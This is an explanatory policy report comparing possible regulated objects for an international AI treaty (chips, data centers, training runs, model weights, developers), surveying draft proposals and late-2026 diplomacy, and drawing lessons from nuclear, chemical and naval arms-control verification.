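# What an AI agreement should regulate: chips, data centers, training runs, models or developers

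## What an AI agreement can attach its obligations to

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a treaty or looser accord in which states accept common duties or limits on how they and the companies under their laws build and use AI systems. Researchers and campaigners have published drafts of such agreements since 2023, but no treaty in force limits the development of the most capable models.

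An inspector cannot count, photograph or seal "AI", so an AI agreement has to attach its obligations to something more specific, such as a chip, a building, a computation, a file or a company. This is the agreement's regulated object, and the choice affects what the agreement can limit or reveal. For example, a cap on the size of new training runs does not restrict models that already exist, and a register of chips does not show what the chips are computing.

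### From chip to chatbot

An AI agreement can attach its obligations to different stages of building a model and bringing it to users, starting with hardware. AI chips are processors specialized for the arithmetic of training and running models, and very few firms can make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has drafted a treaty under which governments would halt work on superhuman AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, NVIDIA designs most of the chips, and TSMC fabricates them on machines that only ASML makes.

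Computing capacity is usually measured against NVIDIA's H100 chip. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion arithmetic operations per second at 16-bit precision, a number format common in training. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and compares 16 of them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's proposal, puts the 2025 cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or about $31,000 each.

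Work on the most capable models takes thousands of such chips, which operators install in data centers, buildings that supply the power, the cooling and the fast connections between chips. There a developer carries out a training run, a computation that sets or changes the numbers inside a model. The size of a run is its total of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.7. A person who did one per second on a pocket calculator would need about 31 million years to match what an H100 can do in one second. Training totals are larger still. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros, would occupy a single H100 at full speed for 32 years, or a thousand of them for 12 days. (Real chips fall well short of full speed, so real runs take longer.)

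Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. Given "the kettle is on the", it should learn to favor "stove". Any later training is called post-training. One kind is fine-tuning, which usually takes far less computation than pre-training. For example, a company might show the model thousands of customer questions paired with good replies until it answers in the same manner.

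A training run produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Current systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to Scher and colleagues. At two bytes each, a trillion weights make a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive the size of a wallet. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run, copy or fine-tune the model.

Inference is running a model without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a request for a pancake recipe. As a rule of thumb, a model does about two operations per weight for each word fragment it produces, so a recipe of 500 fragments from a model with 100 billion weights takes about 10^14 FLOP, or a tenth of a second on one H100 at full speed. It takes ten billion such recipes to equal one training run of 10^24 FLOP, though the total for a popular service adds up.

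A treaty can regulate any stage on this path. It can cover chips, the factories that make them, or the data centers that house them. It can also cover training runs, which are events and therefore harder to see than buildings, or model weights, which are closest to the danger and the easiest thing on the path to copy. Or it can place duties on developers, who can be identified and located and whose employees might disclose violations, or regulate how people deploy models.

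### States sign, and firms have to comply

Treaties bind states, but private companies do most of the work that an AI treaty would restrict. Regulating any of these objects therefore requires both international and national law. In the treaty, a state promises not to do the forbidden thing itself and not to let anyone under its jurisdiction do it. It then has to pass a statute and empower an agency to enforce it. The MIRI draft includes both promises and requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency for its restrictions on research. Robert Trager and others (2023) based their proposal on national regulation, with an international body certifying jurisdictions whose regulation of AI developers meets a common standard.

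The two layers can fail separately. A company may deceive its government, or a government may ignore violations by a company it favors. The difference matters a great deal if the agreement regulates licensed developers, because foreign inspectors would then depend largely on the records of a national agency that may have reasons to be lenient. It hardly matters for some other objects, such as chips, since an undeclared warehouse of them is a violation whoever hid it.

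Firms can also make promises directly, outside treaty law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026 and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power.

### Four tests for a regulated object

How good a candidate is depends on whether other parties can verify compliance, how a party could evade the rule, which uses of AI the rule covers, and whether states have ever accepted a similar rule.

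Hardware is much easier to verify than what a model can do. Girish Sastry and others have called compute, the computing capacity or computation used for AI, "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) repeats the phrase in its review of treaty proposals. The same review cites the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Rewording a test question can significantly change a model's score.

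A state can evade an agreement by breaking it, for instance by hiding a data center. A developer may also follow its terms and still defeat its purpose, for instance by finding a training method that produces the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen. Models trained at a given scale become more capable as algorithms and data improve, so a fixed limit on training scale becomes less restrictive over time even if everyone obeys it.

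Coverage is easy to overlook, because a fully verifiable rule can still miss the harm that worried its supporters. The MIRI draft deliberately lets people keep using current AI, so it does little about misuse of models that are already available. Scholefield and colleagues exclude effects on jobs, the environment and global inequality from their review, saying that the proposals do not directly apply to these issues.

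Precedents from other fields matter because no AI treaty of this kind has a track record to learn from. The MIRI draft, for example, takes its short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and its rules for consolidating hardware from the START I treaty on nuclear missiles. Such precedents are evidence that governments can agree to admit inspectors, but weaker evidence that the same methods will work for AI, because an AI model, unlike a missile, can be copied onto a portable drive.

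An object that does well on one test often does badly on another. Training compute is popular because inspectors can estimate it and because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. Critics in Scholefield and colleagues' review reply that this tendency is an observed pattern, not a law of nature, which limits how well compute can stand in for risk. But rules tied more closely to risk are harder to apply. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected capabilities in its threshold, but concedes that they are hard to predict and that this part may be hard to enforce.

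### The main draft proposals

Most drafts so far attach their obligations to the training run. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global compute cap, which its parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review. Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in their review, using a compute threshold only to decide who comes under scrutiny. Above the threshold, auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance practices, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

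Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would make a state's access to advanced chips depend on how well it regulates AI at home. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others (2024) sort AI development by level of risk. Only an international joint laboratory could proceed above a "tolerable" level, and nobody could proceed above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed.

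| Proposal | Date | Author | Regulated object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap | 2023 | Miotti and Wasil | Training runs, with a threshold of 10^21 FLOP |
| Jurisdictional certification | 2023 | Trager and others | Each state's regulation of AI developers, with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP |
| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | 2024 | Cass-Beggs and others | AI development, by level of risk |
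| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | March 2025 | Scholefield and colleagues | Training runs above a compute threshold, then the model and its developer |
| Secure Chips Agreement | 2025 | Belfield | Advanced AI chips |
| MIRI draft | November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Training runs, chips, chip factories, data centers and some research |

The MIRI draft is the most detailed of these and attaches obligations to several objects. It is a proposed agreement between the United States and China that other states would join later. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It bans new training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it requires approval and monitoring for permitted runs above 10^22. Because software is hard to monitor, the draft enforces these limits through hardware.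 States must move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, submit chip factories to monitoring, and let inspectors check what the chips are doing. The draft also restricts certain research, because better algorithms could achieve the same result with less computation. An international technical body would verify compliance, under a council in which the United States and China would each hold a veto.

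The proposed agreement is drastic, with a ban on training that starts below the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), neither of which was at the frontier in late 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing beneficial AI, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. They think this is worthwhile because they expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction, a premise that many experts do not share. The verification methods are relevant even to readers who reject the premise, since a treaty with a much higher limit would still need a way to find the chips and check what they are doing.

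### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments are far from choosing among these objects. The broadest official move so far is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched on September 21 with 22 signatories, including themselves. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

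As Hindustan Times (2026) noted, the call is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at its launch. Its wording leans toward regulating models and their developers, with capability as the trigger for obligations. The comparison with the IAEA is a little generous, because that agency's inspectors can weigh and measure nuclear material, while nobody yet has an equally dependable way to measure a model's capabilities.

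President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against a drift toward global governance. China did not sign the Nordic call either, but the Irish Times quoted the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, asking for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the possibility of a UN framework convention modeled on the climate treaties.

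The two leading AI powers have agreed on something much smaller. At their Washington summit in late September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI, with an exchange due in November. Trump told reporters at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On the eve of the two countries' next meeting, it was still unclear what would count as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor AFP consulted asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

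That next meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. The day after, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The pledge attaches to a use of AI, which is not the main object of any draft in the table. It would be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell from a missile launch whether a person weighed the decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Udinmwen (2026),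 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In its own account of the meeting, China promised, in general terms, more cooperation on AI.

According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that account did not mention chips, which are arguably the easiest of these objects to count. The United States is regulating chips unilaterally, with controls aimed at China. On November 16, three days before the meeting, its Commerce Department tightened export controls again to cover Chinese firms that rent advanced American chips in data centers abroad.

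Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". MIRI does not expect states to adopt its draft right away either, and has sketched a sequence of smaller steps toward it. One early step is a secure line between senior American and Chinese officials, which the incident channel would roughly provide if the two governments build it. The sequence also calls for both countries to track AI hardware at home and tell each other in advance about major training runs. Those two steps would require the governments to agree on what counts as a chip or a major run, and neither appears in the reported results of the Washington or Shenzhen summits.

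## How nuclear, chemical and naval treaties chose what to regulate

Negotiators of earlier arms treaties also had to find something that inspectors could count or measure. They feared a nuclear war, a gas attack or a stronger enemy fleet, and the treaties they wrote regulate kilograms of plutonium, chemical plants, missile launchers, the tonnage of warships and the size of underground explosions. In most cases they had a good reason for the choice, but it left something dangerous unregulated.

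### Accounting for nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 commits states without nuclear weapons never to acquire them. Any bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and can be weighed, whereas inspectors cannot observe intentions and bomb designs are easy to hide. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for agreements under the treaty, therefore puts all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities under safeguards, the agency's term for its accounting and inspection measures. Diplomats call agreements based on this model comprehensive agreements, or INFCIRC/153 agreements after its document number.

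The main method is bookkeeping. Operators keep accounts for each "material balance area", a plant or part of a plant where they can measure everything that enters and leaves. At the end of a period they take stock, and inspectors check both the books and the stock. The agency calls any shortfall "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110. If the stocktaking finds 109.5, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is half a kilogram, which could mean theft, residue in the pipes or a faulty scale.

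The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around the "significant quantity". Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. How fast inspectors need to detect a loss depends on the material's form, because some forms take longer to turn into bomb components. The agency estimates that this takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

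This accounting is inexact. At plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the agency expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 percent in the material balance. For a plant that handles 800 kilograms in a period, that is 8 kilograms, so a whole significant quantity could disappear and the shortfall could still look like ordinary measurement error. The model agreement supplements the accounting with seals and surveillance.

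Some critics think the threshold is too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, repeats a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut both figures by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235.

### Why Iraq changed the inspections

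Before 1972, safeguards agreements covered only listed items, usually a reactor or fuel that a foreign supplier had provided. A few of these agreements, known by their document number, INFCIRC/66, are still in force. A state could accept inspectors at one reactor and exclude them from another. Israel did so, according to the agency's study *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989). Inspectors had access to a 5-megawatt research reactor and some American heavy water, but not to the 26-megawatt reactor at the Negev Nuclear Research Centre.

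The comprehensive agreements formally closed this gap by covering all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, but inspectors mostly checked declarations. The 1989 study lists Iraq, an NPT party with a comprehensive agreement since 1972, as having two small research reactors, an experimental fuel plant and a storage facility.

In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been running a secret weapons program. Historian David Fischer observed, in an excerpt printed in the IAEA Bulletin's *Arms Control & Verification* (1997), that this first known breach of a safeguards agreement came through clandestine plants that nobody was watching. Iraq had not needed to falsify its accounts of nuclear material. Fischer added that without the war, the IAEA might have learned of the program only when Iraq showed the world a bomb.

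The UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq powers that no safeguards agreement contains, including unlimited access to any place and any person. Iraq still stripped uranium-enrichment equipment from two sites, hid it, and denied inspectors access to the hiding places, according to agency findings reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors eventually carried out more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites.

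Ordinary safeguards could not work like this everywhere. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, said that it could not scour dozens of countries "in a blind search" for hidden plants. In 1992 the agency's governing board confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites and agreed to give them more information. In 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept the protocol declare much more, including research and the manufacture of nuclear-related equipment. Inspectors may visit more places and take environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces for traces of enriched uranium.

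Nuclear inspectors went from checking only that a country's declaration was correct to checking that it was also complete. Completeness is much harder to establish, although accounting can help. In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency used chemical analysis of North Korean plutonium and waste to show that the government had separated more plutonium than it had declared, without finding the missing material. North Korea then refused a special inspection, and the agency reported the breach to the UN Security Council.

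### Lists, plants and purposes in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons posed a different problem, because many of their ingredients are ordinary industrial products. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A ban on every chemical that could serve as a weapon would close a large part of the chemical industry.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, defines a weapon mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical, or a precursor used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, agriculture, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack.

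A definition that relied on intent alone would be easy to abuse, since any government could claim a peaceful purpose. So the drafters also required the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the stated purpose. India's National Authority CWC, which implements the convention there, explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that this objective element guards against abuse of the intent test. A laboratory that tests gas masks could plausibly have a few grams of nerve agent, but not several tons.

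The convention also lists chemicals in three schedules so that inspectors know where to go. The schedules rank chemicals by the risk they pose and the extent of their civilian use. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful uses. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. The Annex on Chemicals, as reproduced in a Canadian parliamentary bill, states that the schedules serve verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

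The convention also requires states to declare plants that make large amounts of many unlisted organic chemicals, because a factory that makes an unlisted pesticide may have the equipment to make a nerve agent. The purpose, according to the American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, is to identify facilities capable of producing chemical agents or their precursors. *Thresholds*, another page from India's National Authority CWC, lists the amounts above which plants are open to inspection: 10 tonnes a year for one large class of Schedule 2 chemicals, and 200 tonnes for both Schedule 3 chemicals and the unlisted ones. These thresholds are generally ten times those for declaration, which exempts small users from these inspections.

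Each part covers a weakness in the others. Lists become outdated when chemists invent new agents. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on any schedule at the time, but the ban by purpose already covered it, and the parties added Novichoks to Schedule 1 the following year. Chlorine has never been on the schedules because it has so many civilian uses, but under the ban by purpose it became a chemical weapon when the Syrian military dropped it on towns. A ban by purpose doesn't identify which sites to inspect, however, while plant declarations show what a country could make but not what it intends.

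The convention still has gaps. It permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and Russia relied on this in 2002 when its forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theater to end a siege, killing more than 120 hostages. The volume thresholds are also better suited to detecting a military program than a terrorist cell that needs a few kilograms.

### Warships, launchers and missiles

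Naval negotiators chose to regulate ships by size. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy quotas of battleship tonnage and limited any new battleship to 35,000 tons. Other warships, apart from aircraft carriers, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. The treaty did not limit how many of these smaller ships a navy could build, and the powers were soon competing to build cruisers just under the limit. To close this gap, the London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the quotas to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

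Battleships in harbor were easy to count, but their weight was harder to check, and the naval treaties had no inspectors. In the 1930s, Germany accepted a 35,000-ton limit on battleships and declared the *Bismarck* at that weight, but built it at more than 41,000 tons.

Half a century later, American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar choice about nuclear missiles. The warheads were the danger, but they were small and hidden from satellites under the missiles' nose cones. Satellites could see silos, and submarines under construction. So the 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes) but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries were developing missiles that could drop several warheads on separate targets, and their arsenals grew for years while the number of launchers hardly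 changed.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 counted warheads by attribution. The parties agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many. An American Minuteman III counted as three and a Soviet SS-18 as ten. Neither side's total could exceed 6,000, and inspectors could check that a selected missile carried no more than its assigned number. The rules were looser for bombers. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, so the treaty's count for bombers was well below the number of weapons they could deliver.

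New START, signed in 2010, counted the actual number of warheads on deployed missiles instead of using an assigned number. Each side reported how many warheads its deployed missiles carried, and inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. Each bomber still counted as one warhead, and the treaty did not limit warheads in storage or on short-range weapons.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with nothing to replace it. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but Trump called for a new and better treaty. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said shortly afterward that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither country has a right under the lapsed treaty to check the other's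 numbers.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 avoided most of these counting problems by banning a whole class of missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all 2,692 of their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, along with the launchers. Under the ban, a single missile was a violation, so inspectors did not have to determine whether a country had exceeded a quota. However, the treaty let each side remove and keep the warheads before destroying the missiles, and it did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

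Range was also open to dispute. The United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometers. Russia replied that the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers. Observers cannot tell how far a missile can fly by looking at it on the ground. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### Nuclear tests

Test bans regulate an event, so they are the closest precedent for a limit on training runs, which are also events that leave a lasting product.

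In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Such tests spread fallout or produce signals that other countries can detect from far away. But the instruments of the time could not reliably distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes. The United States wanted about seven on-site inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union would accept only two or three, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

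The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow weapons development, because testing moved underground. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was high enough to let most weapons development continue. It was also hard to verify, because yields had to be estimated from seismic waves, which travel differently through different rock. The hard rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried them unusually well, so an explosion there looked larger from abroad than an equal one in Nevada. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, partly on the basis of yield estimates that other seismologists thought too high. The treaty entered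 into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better measurements, including some at the test site itself.

A limit on training compute could lead to the same kind of argument. Inspectors would have to infer the size of a run from electricity use, chip records or other indirect evidence, and a developer near the limit could dispute their estimate. The 1974 negotiators expected honest errors and recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

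### Proxies and how they fail

With partial exceptions, these treaties regulate a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the danger. A proxy can fail because a state hides the regulated object, as Iraq did with its uranium plants, and better inspection can help with this. It can also fail because a state gets the same military advantage from something the treaty does not count, as with 10,000-ton cruisers, missiles with several warheads and underground tests. More inspectors would not have helped in those cases, because the activity was legal.

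The parties often repaired these gaps, but slowly. Extending the naval quotas from battleships to cruisers took eight years, and moving from freezing launchers in SALT to counting warheads in START took nineteen. The Additional Protocol came twenty-five years after the first comprehensive safeguards model. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would also prohibit underground tests, opened for signature thirty-three years after the 1963 treaty and is still not in force. AI developers change their methods in months, so an agreement that needed a new treaty for each repair would probably be out of date most of the time.

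The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most durable of these treaties because its ban covers more chemicals than the list that guides inspectors. A new nerve agent is illegal as soon as someone makes it as a weapon, even if no inspector is looking for it. An AI agreement could copy this by banning a dangerous result and using compute or chips only to decide where to inspect. That would be difficult because dangerous capabilities are far harder to identify than nerve agents.

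### How far the nuclear analogy applies to AI

Advocates of AI treaties cite the nuclear regime more than any other. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases the comparison on hardware, which has an even narrower supply chain than nuclear technology. He notes that each item on the list of dual-use nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Belfield also defends compute as a proxy for risk, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. He concedes that the argument would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers no longer needed large concentrations of it.

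Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. A count of them should match the records exactly, with no 1 percent margin that could conceal a theft. The IAEA already treats nuclear material this way when it comes as countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and regards any shortfall as a problem to investigate.

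An inventory of chips would show much less than an inventory of nuclear material, though. Plutonium that goes into a bomb is missing from the civilian stock. Safeguards on nuclear material also end once the IAEA determines that it has been consumed or diluted beyond use. A chip that has spent three months on a forbidden training run is still in its rack, so the count doesn't change.

A reactor is a better nuclear comparison for a chip, because inspectors have to know how it has been used. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an example of misuse in which an operator places undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor, turns some of it into plutonium and takes it out again. To detect this, inspectors examine the reactor's operating records and monitor its power. An AI agreement based on chips would likewise need to check how their owners use them, which is harder than counting them.

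The idea of a significant quantity does not transfer well to chips either. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly with weapon design, while the number of chips needed for a training run depends on how long the developer will wait. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two years at full speed. Scher and colleagues also expect training methods to improve, which would reduce the number of chips needed over time.

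The nuclear analogy is weakest for trained models. The material unaccounted for (MUF) equation works because matter is conserved, so material that arrives in one place must have left another. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the owner's inventory shows no loss. A government that seizes one copy cannot be sure that no others remain. Nuclear controls have a similar weakness because they cannot remove knowledge, as the IAEA Bulletin acknowledged about Iraq. Inspectors had destroyed or removed the components of Iraq's program by 1997, but its scientists still knew how to rebuild it. Rebuilding would still have required years and large plants, whereas someone with a copy of the weights needs only suitable hardware to run the model.

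AI chips also have a wider range of civilian users than nuclear materials. Power stations, laboratories and hospitals use nuclear materials, but few other organizations have a reason to hold plutonium. The chips that train an advanced model can also serve a bank, a film studio or a weather office. The chemical convention is a closer precedent here, because its inspectors already work in ordinary factories and use thresholds to leave most firms alone. However, a chemical inspector can identify a tank's contents from a sample, whereas AI chips perform much the same arithmetic whether they are training a banned model or a permitted one.

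The nuclear regime places its heaviest duties on states that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognized nuclear powers choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. An AI agreement that exempted the states with the most to inspect, the United States and China, would leave out most of the work on advanced models. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better guide to inspections between rivals. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. The MIRI draft would apply similar monitoring to chip factories, but the most important ones are in Taiwan.

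## Regulating AI chips and their production

A chip-based rule would track each AI chip from manufacture to disposal. The United States has had a partial version since October 2022, when it began restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Those controls apply only to some buyers, but they provide the best evidence so far on how to define an AI chip and how many chips reach restricted buyers anyway.

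### Defining an AI chip

The MIRI draft covers specialized circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and other hardware that people could effectively repurpose for AI. It leaves the details to an annex that nobody has written. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so the draft requires owners to declare any group of chips that could train or run AI models and has enough computing capacity, regardless of what the chips were designed for.

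The measure is Total Processing Performance (TPP), which American export controls also use:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula doubles this figure because each multiplication and addition counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs about 494.5 trillion of these steps per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it is about twice as fast, but the bit length is half as large, so its TPP hardly changes. A manufacturer therefore gains little by quoting a chip's speed in a different number format.

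The same scale applies to gaming hardware. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card for PC games, has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of an H100's. One card is far below any limit in the draft, but 48 of them reach the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, above which chips must go into a declared facility. This seems sensible, since 48 linked cards can train a model and a single gamer poses no threat.

Factory inspectors, however, have to decide which chips to track before anyone assembles them into a cluster, so a total for the cluster does not help them. Scher and colleagues say that current AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their special units for multiplying matrices. They note that this describes only present chips, because designs change. They also concede that a chip's appearance reveals little about what it can do, so inspectors would probably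 need the design files as well as access to the production line.

Any fixed threshold also encourages manufacturers to design chips that fall just below it, much as navies built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton treaty limit. NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with American export controls. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States restricted that chip too in April 2025.

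Each generation of chips is also more powerful than the last, so the number of chips is not a reliable measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI's figures imply that one B200, a later NVIDIA chip, equals about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI also found that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it builds with Google, rose by about 65 percent in number but doubled in computing capacity. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting in H100-equivalents. But as chips improve, its threshold allows fewer of them outside monitored facilities, with a limit of sixteen H100s or six B200s.

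The draft has a second, much wider category of "advanced computer chips", which includes anything made with 28-nanometer technology or better. That technology dates from around 2011 and is used to make ordinary chips for cars and home electronics. Parties could trade these chips freely with each other but would need authorization to sell them to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could therefore have trouble buying parts for products that have nothing to do with AI.

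### From the factory to the scrapyard

Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, the agreement's technical body would coordinate monitoring of plants that make logic chips (the main processors) or high-bandwidth memory. It would then track the chips through testing, packaging and assembly until they are installed in a declared facility. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The agreement's council could also cap annual production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing from the agreement.

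Each party would register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Parties could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders.

The draft is stricter about machines that make chips. Selling one, even to another party to the agreement, would require a consensus of the council, so at first both the United States and China would have to agree. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many. They particularly worry about a country that joins, builds up its factories and then leaves.

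Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until someone destroyed them under supervision and filed a destruction certificate. Owners could not salvage or resell the parts without permission. Otherwise, a company could write off a thousand working chips as defective and hide them.

The main gap is that chips outside the larger clusters could stay where they are, unregistered. States would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone gathers enough of them to cross the threshold. The notes suggest watching sales above one H100-equivalent, but someone could stay below that by buying gaming cards two at a time. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip but decided against it, because they expect few H100-class chips to be left once states have registered the larger clusters.

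### Chips as a reward for oversight

The MIRI draft would track chips to restrict what people do with them, while Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use access to chips as an incentive. A state could import large quantities of the most advanced chips only if an international AI agency had found that the state's regulation of AI met common safeguards. This is modeled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes exports of nuclear material conditional on IAEA safeguards. A state that lost access could regain it by returning to compliance.

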